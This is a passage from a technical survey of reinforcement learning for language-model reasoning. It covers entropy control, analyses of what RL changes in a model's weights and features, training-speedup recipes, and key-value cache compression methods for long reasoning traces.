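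Entropy was also a weaker signal than attention in Li and colleagues' credit-assignment experiments.

Average entropy can also mislead because most tokens carry out routine steps, and the average falls as the model masters them. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning* instead measured how evenly the model used its different planning phrases, and found that this diversity often increased while token entropy fell. A collapse in average entropy therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped exploring new strategies.

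### When preserving entropy does not help

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model with GRPO and many variants to test whether preserving entropy improves accuracy. The table shows averages over five maths tests. The last column is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

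| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Drop random tokens with positive advantage | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Add entropy to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Reweight all tokens with positive advantage | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

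Entropy varied by a factor of about 30, but accuracy varied by little more than two points. Training with Clip-Cov gave no higher accuracy than plain GRPO or dropping randomly chosen tokens with a positive advantage. Adding entropy to the advantage, which was meant to encourage exploration, made the entropy collapse slightly worse but gave one of the highest accuracies.

The last column is more favourable to entropy control. The share of problems solved at least once was 4.5 percentage points higher with Clip-Cov than with GRPO, and 2.7 points higher than with random dropping. Clip-Cov apparently preserved a wider range of solutions without making a typical response more likely to be correct. That range could still help a developer who samples many answers or plans to train for longer. Cui and colleagues found their largest gains at 32 billion parameters, a size that Jin and colleagues did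 not test.

Jin and colleagues also give a simpler account of the collapse, attributing it to tokens with positive advantage. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage reduced entropy to 0.015, while training only on those with zero or negative advantage left it at 0.884. This agrees with the covariance result, because sampled tokens are usually already likely, and a positive advantage makes them more so. Their best method keeps entropy near a target by adjusting the weight of all positive-advantage tokens, so it does not need to identify which individual tokens are important.

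Entropy also did not reliably predict performance during training. Accuracy on programming problems rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.89, but the relation was weak on most of the maths tests. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its initial level, accuracy on the 2024 AIME continued to improve, so a model can become more accurate without losing entropy. This limits what one can infer from Cui and colleagues' curve, which describes runs without entropy control.

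Reducing entropy is sometimes useful. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy as the only reward, without any correct answers, and reports better reasoning. If a model's confident answers are usually right, making it more confident can improve its typical response even as it narrows the range of solutions.

Practitioners still use entropy control. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes adopting Clip-Cov after an earlier change had raised the clipping limit for every token. The reason was that entropy collapsed unevenly across tokens, the same pattern that Cui and colleagues found. The collection also warns that different families of runs used different Clip-Cov settings, so anyone who mixes them up cannot reproduce the results.

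Other researchers use entropy to shorten responses or assess them. *PEAR* (2025) includes entropy in the reward to control the length of reasoning without setting a token budget. *EDIS* (2026) tracks how entropy rises and falls over a response and finds patterns that help distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. An average over the whole response would hide these patterns, just as average entropy during training can hide a growing variety of plans.

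## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model, and the training recipes built on it

Some researchers use entropy and clipping to adjust reinforcement learning while it runs. Others compare a model before, during and after training to find out what changed. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, or moves the weights along a simple path, developers might reach the same result with less training. Several recipes try to do this. The largest measured saving is a 6.1-fold reduction in training steps, but it was measured on one small model with a modest accuracy target.

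### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Ward and colleagues found that fine-tuning reuses a backtracking direction already present in the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for reasoning behaviours in general. They built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and a reasoning model determines when to steer it.

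They first used an SAE to find a list of behaviours. They averaged the activations over each of 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces and trained the SAE on these averages. An SAE usually has thousands of features, but theirs had 5 to 50, which forced it to sort the sentences into broad types. A language model then named each type from examples and scored the resulting lists. Lists of 10 to 20 categories worked reasonably well, although nobody checked the scores against human judgement.

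For each category, they trained a steering vector to make the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model wrote at the same point and less likely to write its own continuation. They also trained a general "bias" vector on randomly chosen reasoning to capture stylistic features such as first-person writing.

When the hybrid runs, the reasoning model reads the text so far and the SAE picks out the most active category. The system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations at several strengths, then keeps the token that the reasoning model finds most probable. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

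gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives the results on MATH-500.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled R1, 1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled R1, 8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled R1, 14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% | 8.5% |
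| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled R1, 32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% | 12.0% |

The last two rows use the same base model, yet its score differs by four points, so small differences in the table mean little.

The hybrid recovered 91% of the gap with QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained with reinforcement learning, and between 3.5% and 58% with the distilled models. Distillation may therefore add something that these vectors cannot draw out of the base model, but one model trained with reinforcement learning is thin evidence for that difference. The order reversed on GSM8K, where the hybrid using the same 32-billion-parameter base model recovered 82% of the gap to the R1-distilled model and 58% of the gap to QwQ-32B, although both gaps were under four points.

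Timing accounts for less of the gain than the paper's title suggests. In ablations on the QwQ-32B pair, the bias vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, or 13.4 of the 21 points the hybrid gained. Accuracy was 77.8% when the system chose categories at random and 77.2% when it used random vectors instead of trained ones. Applying the right vector at the right time therefore added about seven points. The reasoning model also helps choose each steered token, so it may contribute some knowledge of its own.

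The hybrid is a diagnostic tool. It saves no computation, because the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model throughout. Venhoff and colleagues propose that targeted changes to activations might eventually replace some training of the weights.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

The hybrid bears on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or sharpens existing ones. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training raised accuracy on the first attempt but reduced the set of problems the model could solve in up to 256 attempts. It concluded that the base model already had the capability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan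 and Du, 2025) supports this view, because it matched the performance of reinforcement learning without any training, by resampling the base model's text to favour likely continuations.

By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. One checkpoint from this line of work trained for over 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Shorter runs on one kind of problem might miss abilities that take longer to develop.

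Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994). By pass@256 it can solve the problem, but a user who asks once will nearly always get a wrong answer. Raising 2% to 80% is a large practical gain, whether or not it counts as a new ability. Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, because with enough attempts, faulty reasoning may occasionally produce the right number.

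Two recent papers examine the inside of a model during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the increase is about three problems. The high starting value is stronger evidence that training sharpened existing abilities than the small rise is that it added new ones.

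They then planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operator, and trained probes to detect them from the activations. For the altered numbers, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, a range no wider than the measurement error. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the intermediate steps. In this model, training apparently changed the output without improving the internal representation of arithmetic errors.

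Bangera and Gupta suggest that a probe trained to detect errors before reinforcement learning should keep working afterwards without retraining. A constant AUC does not guarantee this, because the information could remain readable while its direction in the activations shifts. Confirming their suggestion would require testing an old probe on a new checkpoint.

### Formatting first, reasoning later

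Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a wider range of features. The numbering of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in another trained separately. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training one SAE on activations pooled from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and all its checkpoints, so each feature keeps the same meaning throughout training.

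Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were larger in late layers, with a maximum shift of 0.060 at layer 27 compared with 0.013 at layer 6. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps, and weakened features for the objects and units in the problem.

Du and colleagues scored answers in two ways to separate formatting from reasoning. Strict accuracy requires the right answer in the required format, while lenient accuracy ignores the format. Brief training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the format from 9.2% to 53.3%, but changed lenient accuracy much less. Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model had nearly the same effect, raising strict accuracy to 19.2% and use of the format to 60.0%. Du and colleagues estimate that, overall, this steering recovers about 80% of the gain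 from reinforcement learning. Most of that gain evidently came from putting answers in the required format.

After another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy was also 40.8%. Nearly all answers now had the right format, so the 10.8-point increase in lenient accuracy reflects better problem solving. Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal sharply reduced accuracy, but adding them to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain. Formatting is apparently much easier to reproduce with a fixed vector than a calculation that takes many steps.

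A separate test on a Qwen2.5 maths model used 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is clear evidence of sharpening on those problems, but GSM8K is easy, and the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt.

The evidence favours sharpening when small models are trained briefly on school arithmetic. It does not settle what happens over thousands of steps on harder and more varied tasks. *ProRL* reports new abilities in that setting, and the longer run by Du and colleagues lends some support to that finding. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, so a recipe that looks faster in a short test may mainly be teaching the model the answer format sooner.

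### Small updates and number precision

Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured each change as a fraction of the weights' size. In Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, long stretches of pretraining changed the weights by 37% to 38% and supervised fine-tuning by 15% to 16%. Reinforcement learning starting from the base model changed them by only 0.06% to 0.15%.

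These small changes have large effects. Shiromani used KL divergence to measure how far each change shifted the model's next-token probabilities, then divided that by the shift from random changes of the same size. This ratio, called leverage, was 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement learning from the base model and about 5 for supervised fine-tuning. Leverage tends to fall as supervised training moves the weights further, so part of the difference comes from how far each stage moves them.

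Small updates can also look sparse, meaning that most weights do not change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported that reinforcement learning changed about a fifth of the weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement on newer models and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning.

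Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few digits of precision. Between 0.5 and 1, its numbers are about 0.0039 apart, so a weight of 0.75 that moves by 0.001 rounds back to 0.75 and appears unchanged. Around 0.01, the spacing is about 0.00006, so the same change would be visible. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to make the updates larger, most of the sparsity disappeared.

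Rounding can also interfere with training. Many training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, on which small updates can accumulate. Without that copy, rounding may erase each small update before the next one is added. In Shiromani's supervised and preference-training runs without the copy, 99% of the weights stayed frozen at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and 36% to 46% did at a rate 100 times as high. At the two lower learning rates tested, models with the 32-bit copy moved 1.5 to 14 times as far as those without it. A developer who designs a sparse training method around such frozen weights could therefore be reproducing an effect of rounding.

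### Where the updates go, and which adapter to use

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning also avoids the most important directions in a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The parts with the largest strengths σ are the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from these parts alone and called the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix the principal weights. The weights that reinforcement learning visibly changed overlapped with the principal weights less than chance would predict. Reinforcement learning also rotated the principal directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

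Both comparisons have confounds. Supervised fine-tuning usually moves the weights much further, and a larger change can rotate them more. Rounding is also more likely to hide changes to large weights than to small ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the principal weights that did change were mostly small, which is what rounding would produce.

They also found that five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they scrambled the weights of selected layers in a way that preserved the model's behaviour, the overlap with an unscrambled run fell to chance in those layers. They conclude that the pretrained weights guide where updates go. But small weights are in the same places at the start of every run, and scrambling moves them, so rounding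 could account for part of these results too.

The training experiments give more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues let reinforcement learning update only selected weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. Updating only the principal weights gave the slowest progress and markedly lower accuracy. Updating only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely tracked ordinary training and reached comparable accuracy. This supports the claim that the principal weights are a poor choice for training. However, freezing 30% of the weights is only a modest saving.

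The finding has a more practical use in choosing an adapter. LoRA, a common way to reduce the memory needed for training, freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A 2025 report from Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 can match full training in reinforcement learning. It also suggested that more advanced variants such as PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the principal directions, should do even better.

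Zhu and colleagues predicted the opposite and tested both adapters, PiSSA and LoRA, at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear advantage over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early in training. The runs lasted 200 steps on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a further test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The analysis therefore supports choosing plain LoRA, but it has not produced a better adapter. Adapters designed for reinforcement learning are still only a proposal.

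### Extrapolating a training run

If weights move steadily in one direction during training, developers could calculate where they will end up and skip some of the steps. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training. With reinforcement learning, more than 70% of the weights had an R², the share of a weight's variation that the line explains, above 0.7. With supervised fine-tuning, the values centred around 0.4. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three reinforcement learning algorithms. Token log-probabilities followed similar paths, and "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely.

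Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the reward. Uniform credit rewards or penalises many tokens wrongly, but over many updates these errors tend to cancel, and what remains is a steady push towards whatever successful responses have in common. Their analysis makes this precise for the early part of training, while the weights are still close to their starting point. The update g is then approximately

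g ≈ √(p / (1 − p)) · v

where p is the success rate and v is the average gradient for successful responses at the start. The direction v stays fixed. The multiplier is 0.5 at a success rate of 20%, 1 at 50% and 2 at 80%, so the steps change in size but keep pointing the same way.

They tested the explanation by adding noise to supervised fine-tuning. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added too much noise. Noise therefore contributes to the effect, but adding it does not bring supervised training to the level of reinforcement learning. They also ruled out small learning rates, the choice of optimiser and earlier supervised training as the main cause.

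A good straight-line fit to past data can mislead, because a quantity that wanders at random may also appear to follow a trend. Prediction is a stricter test. Given the weights at steps t₀ and t₁, the predicted weights at a later step t′ are

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β · (W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where β = (t′ − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

Predicting step 900 from steps 0 and 300 gives a β of 3. Extrapolating beyond about that point lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME, because it also magnifies errors in the estimated direction.

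The full method alternates between training and extrapolation, so that real updates can correct the direction. The table compares it with ordinary training for the same number of real training steps. Figures are percentage accuracies, and the average covers MATH-500, LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and two years of AIME.

| Real training steps | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Average of four tests |
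|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.7 → 33.2 | 27.1 → 26.2 | 42.1 → 43.8 |
| 400 | 33.9 → 36.7 | 28.1 → 29.1 | 43.5 → 45.6 |
| 800 | 34.9 → 39.8 | 28.2 → 29.1 | 44.8 → 46.6 |
| 1,200 | 38.3 → 41.2 | 28.6 → 27.6 | 45.9 → 46.8 |

With extrapolation, 800 real steps gave a higher average than 1,200 steps of ordinary training. The headline speedup of 6.1 times comes from alternating 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones. With this schedule, the model passed 38% on the 2024 AIME after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. To reach 40%, the researchers used a more cautious schedule of 100 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, and the speedup fell to 1.6 times. Large savings are evidently easier to get early in training than near the model's best performance.

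These experiments all build on DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Straight paths in larger models suggest extrapolation might work there too, but the reported speedups do not cover larger models.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the model's token scores without changing its weights. This raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, from 44.8% with ordinary training to 46.7%. The 4.2% improvement they report is relative. The method improves accuracy without more training, but generation takes more compute because every token needs scores from two checkpoints.

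### One direction in each update

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains in reasoning concentrate in the largest rank-one component of each weight update, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ in its singular value decomposition, and that this component changes linearly during training. Because the component describes the update rather than the weights themselves, reinforcement learning can have one dominant direction and still avoid the principal directions of the weights. The paper's method, AlphaRL, uses early checkpoints to forecast later updates and speeds up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping most of the reasoning performance.

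The dominant part is the strongest single part of the update, but the remaining parts together were much larger in the experiments Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) reported in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. To get a working rank-one model, researchers have to enlarge the dominant part until it is as big as the whole update. If it were a fifth of the update's size, for example, they would multiply it by five.

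Ye and colleagues also tried keeping only this rank-one part during training, replacing the accumulated update with an enlarged version of it every ten steps. On a number puzzle, the model earned clearly lower training rewards than with ordinary GRPO, but its test accuracy was only slightly lower. They interpret the difference as a form of overfitting, in which the rest of the update raises the training reward without helping on new problems.

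The discarded parts of the update matter for other abilities. Ye and colleagues extracted the rank-one part once, at the end of training, from four models trained only with reinforcement learning. Scores fell by 2.8 to 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro and by 3.8 to 4.5 points on a safety test. They therefore say that their substitution cannot be used to improve training. In at least one case, the rank-one model scored lower on safety than the model had before reinforcement learning (73.2% against 78.3%). Enlarging one direction may itself do damage, beyond the effect of losing the rest of the update.

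If a forecasting method predicts only the strongest direction and its developers test it only on mathematics, they could miss losses in knowledge or safety.

### Amplifying what training changed

A model's output probabilities offer another way to find what reinforcement learning changed. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, all members of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the probability that each token has before and after training:

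Δ = log p_RL(token) − log p_base(token)

The value is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if training made it less likely. Entropy and KL divergence lack this sign, so they cannot show whether a particular token became more or less likely.

The team tested the measure by having the base model generate text and replacing some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Replacing the tokens that training had made much less likely, about 10% of the total, was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Choosing positions by KL divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy required more still. Training keeps most high-entropy positions the same, but these results suggest that entropy alone is an imprecise guide to what training changes.

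The first application amplifies the change when the model runs. At selected positions, the new probability is proportional to

p_RL · (p_RL / p_base)^γ

Suppose training raised one token from 30% to 60% and lowered the only alternative from 70% to 40%. With γ at 0.1, the method raises the favoured token further, from 60% to about 63%. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, amplifying 5.2% of tokens raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 52.5% to 55.3%. Amplifying 20% gave 55.1%, so a small share of tokens was enough for the full gain. That gain is less than one question out of 30, though the team averaged 32 attempts per question. The team names the need to run both the trained model and the base model as the method's main limitation.

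The second application changes training and needs no second model. The team noticed that the tokens with the largest increases tended to have low probabilities. Reinforcement learning already pushes hardest on such tokens, because the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. All else equal, a token with a probability of 10% has a gradient 90 times as large as one with 99%. The team increases this emphasis by adjusting the advantage:

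A′ = [1 + α · (1 − p)] · A

If α is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, a correct response's advantage of +1.73 rises to +3.29 for a token with a probability of 10% and to +1.75 for a token with a probability of 99%. The table shows average results on two years of AIME and the AMC, another mathematics competition.

| Model | Average accuracy, DAPO (%) | Average accuracy, reweighted (%) | Solved at least once in 16, DAPO (%) | Solved at least once in 16, reweighted (%) |
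|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.1 | 43.8 | 57.9 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.3 | 46.8 | 69.2 | 72.5 |

The team also tested a published method that instead gives more weight to high-probability tokens. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached an average accuracy of 43.1%, also above DAPO and only 0.6 points below the team's own method. Since opposite adjustments both appeared to help, the small gain in accuracy is weak evidence that emphasising rare tokens caused it. The methods differ more in the range of problems solved, with 62.3% for the team's method and 53.6% for the reverse. Part of that difference may come from the tighter clipping limit the team used for the reverse method, which also limits exploration.

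Reweighting is one of the easiest of these recipes to adopt because it changes one line of the training objective and uses probabilities that the software already computes. It also depends little on looking inside the network. Comparing the two models suggested the idea, but an engineer could have tried the same formula without that comparison. The team works for the company that trains the Qwen models, but this does not show that the company's released models use the method.

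## Attention analysis and compression of the key-value cache

Attention analysis can help decide which parts of a reasoning trace a model needs to keep in memory. Several methods stay close to normal accuracy on standard maths tests while keeping half of the key-value cache or much less. Their speed gains are harder to establish, because most of the gain comes from serving many requests at once and a model with a reduced cache often produces longer outputs.

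### What the cache stores

At each layer, an attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of every earlier token to set the attention weights. It then uses those weights to add up the earlier tokens' value vectors. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them for reuse.

Consider a model with 48 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Each token needs

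2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 196,608 bytes

or about 0.2 MB, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A 32,768-token trace needs about 6.4 GB. That figure already includes one economy, because in many models several query heads share a key-value head. With 40 query heads and no sharing, the cache would be five times as large.

All requests on a GPU share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1, whose weights take up 15.5 GB and whose cache takes up 4.1 GB for a trace of about 32,000 tokens. An 80 GB GPU therefore has room for about 15 such traces. The GPU must also read the whole cache to generate each new token, so a smaller cache can save time as well as space.

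### Why methods for long prompts fail on long outputs

Eviction, the most common form of compression, permanently deletes some tokens' keys and values. SnapKV, an eviction method from 2024, was built for long documents with short answers. It compresses the prompt once, keeping the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most. A maths problem has a short prompt and a long reasoning trace, so compression has to continue while the model writes.

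Repetition is a problem for attention-based cache compression because repeated passages attend strongly to one another. In one trace, a model calculates that 10% of 30 students is 3, then reflects on the result 13 times. Cai and colleagues found that SnapKV, adapted to run during generation, filled much of the cache with copies of the same conclusion.

Past attention can also be a poor predictor of which cache entries a model will need, since the model may not use an intermediate result until thousands of tokens later. Gou's survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists irrecoverable loss of information as the main risk of eviction. According to *RoCoKV* (2026), deleting the wrong tokens can trap a reasoning model in repetitive loops. *ForesightKV* (2026) tries to avoid such errors by learning to predict each entry's long-term contribution.

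The third difficulty is that fast software does not store the full attention weights, as Li and colleagues found when they used attention to assign credit during training. *Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) instead estimates the attention each key will receive, assuming that future queries follow a normal distribution fitted to recent activations.

### R-KV: attention and redundancy

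R-KV compresses the cache each time the model has written another 128 tokens. It always keeps the latest eight, and uses the attention they pay to each earlier token i as that token's importance, I. It also compares the token's key with all the other keys. A token whose key resembles many others gets a high redundancy score, R, although the method spares the most recent of a set of near-copies. The final score is

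Z_i = λ · I_i − (1 − λ) · R_i

with λ set to 0.1. Suppose one token has an importance of 0.006 and a redundancy of 0.0011, and another has 0.004 and 0.0007. Their scores are −0.00039 and −0.00023, so R-KV prefers the second token, although it receives a third less attention. On MATH-500, attention alone and redundancy alone both did worse than the combination.

The headline result is that the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 kept full accuracy on the 2024 AIME with 10% of the cache. The same model needed 34% on MATH-500, and a 14-billion-parameter model needed 25% on AIME and 54% on MATH-500. Much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the length of the traces. The smaller model needed to keep 1,536 tokens in the cache on AIME and 1,024 on MATH-500, but its average AIME trace was five times as long. The 10% figure is therefore the best of four results and reflects the long AIME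 traces as much as the compression method.

R-KV uses the model's internals (attention weights and keys), but its design came from looking at which tokens SnapKV kept and doesn't rely on any earlier finding about how models reason.

### ThinKV: precision by type of thought

*ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025) combines eviction with quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. It divides the trace into segments of 128 tokens and compresses each segment according to the kind of thinking it contains.

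Ramachandran and colleagues identify the kind of each reasoning segment by measuring attention sparsity, the share of attention weights below 1% of the largest. In some layers, sparsity clusters around three levels. It is highest in segments that express uncertainty or backtrack, which the researchers call transitions, lower in general reasoning, and lowest in execution, such as calculation or writing code. Earlier work, including that of Venhoff and colleagues, had sorted reasoning into categories, but Ramachandran and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on keyword lists.

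They then used two measures from *Thought Anchors*. Counterfactual importance, estimated from 50 rollouts, was highest for reasoning segments and lowest for transitions. Attention suppression indicated that earlier segments lose influence with each transition. They based the compression rules on these results. Transitions get 2 bits per number and other segments get 4, compared with the usual 16. At each new transition, every earlier segment shrinks to the next size in the series 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 tokens.

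The savings from keeping fewer tokens and storing each at lower precision multiply. The average AIME trace in these tests had 9,020 tokens. Keeping 1,024 of them at an average of 3.4 bits takes about 11% × 21%, or 2.4% of the original memory, before overheads. The paper's reported figure is under 3.67% on its harder tests. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) also examines the trade-off between the number of tokens kept and the precision of each.

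The researchers call the accuracy near-lossless, but with 1,024 tokens it fell by 2 to 5 points in these tests:

| Model | AIME (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 14B | 53.3 → 50.0 | 47.9 → 45.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.3 → 70.3 | 55.5 → 50.5 |

Among these methods, ThinKV is the clearest case of an interpretability finding shaping the design, but the finding is not fully settled. *Thought Anchors* ranked uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, among the most important categories, whereas ThinKV ranks transitions last. The two papers used different models, and ThinKV scored long segments rather than sentences. ThinKV also found that in some cases removing a backtracking segment made the model loop endlessly. Deleting any segment completely had a similar effect, so the method always keeps four tokens from each.

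The final method also makes only limited use of the importance ranking. Reasoning and execution get the same number of bits, and only transitions get a different number. In a test on GPT-OSS 20B with eight requests at a time, varying the precision raised throughput by a factor of 1.1, eviction by 1.48 and the two together by 1.51, so most of the gain came from eviction. When a transition occurs, the method shrinks all earlier segments, whatever their type. It uses the full ranking when the cache exceeds its limit without a new transition, and then shrinks the oldest and least important segment.

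### RLKV: finding the heads that need a full cache

Another option is to leave some attention heads a full cache and give the rest very little. Earlier methods of this kind protected retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long context. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, looked instead for the heads that reasoning depends on. Their method, RLKV, freezes the model and gives each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1:

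output = α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and latest tokens only)

GRPO then adjusts only the gates. Correct answers earn a reward, and a penalty pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate should stay high only if its head needs the full cache. The model could already solve the training problems, so a drop in reward reflects damage from compression. After training, the heads with the highest gates keep the full cache, and the others keep only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64.

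To test the selection, the researchers compressed the top-ranked heads first. In two of three models, accuracy fell much faster than when they compressed retrieval heads or random heads. In the third, compressing retrieval heads hurt accuracy about as much. Compressing the selected heads led to repetition and wrong answers, while compressing retrieval heads mostly led to traces that ran past the length limit.

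Here, work on efficiency led to a finding about the model's internals. These heads were selected by their effect on reward, whereas receiver heads are selected by their attention patterns, so the two groups may differ.

On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 scored 79.4% with the full cache. When RLKV reduced the cache by 40%, the model scored 79.6% and finished the test 1.56 times as fast. The paper's headline speedup of 2.06 times comes from a 60% reduction, at which accuracy fell to 73.8%. In a separate comparison at the same reduction, doubling the number of tokens that compressed heads keep brought accuracy back to within half a point of the full cache, but the 2.06 speedup is for the smaller number of tokens.

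### LongFlow: scoring tokens at almost no cost

R-KV and similar methods spend time calculating scores. Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LongFlow*, take theirs from numbers that the attention calculation produces anyway. If a head gives token i an attention weight of α_i, and the token's value vector is v_i, the token contributes α_i·v_i to the output. When α_i is small, deleting the token changes the output by roughly that amount, so its score is

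score_i = α_i · (|v_i1| + |v_i2| + … + |v_id|)

At every step, LongFlow replaces the lowest-scoring token in the cache with the newest one. It scores tokens using only the current query, on the grounds that consecutive queries are usually similar. A single GPU program computes both the attention and the scores.

Devoto and colleagues derived nearly the same score differently. They describe each token's contribution as an addition to the residual stream, a concept from interpretability research for the running total that each layer of a model updates. Su and colleagues derived their score directly from the attention formula, so the concept helps describe the score but evidently isn't necessary for finding it.

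LongFlow raised the throughput of Qwen3-1.7B by a factor of 11.8 with a cache limited to 3,200 tokens, 80% fewer than a 16,000-token output would otherwise require. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of about 1.3% for the larger Qwen3-8B. That average weights every question equally, and 1,318 of the 3,063 questions are easy GSM8K questions, on which accuracy rose slightly. Weighting the eight tests equally gives a loss of about 5.5 points. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 26.7% on the 2025 AIME. The AIME exams are small, but R-KV and two older methods also lost at least 10 points on both at this cache size, so the problem is probably real and not specific to LongFlow.

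### AbridgeKV: training the model to compress

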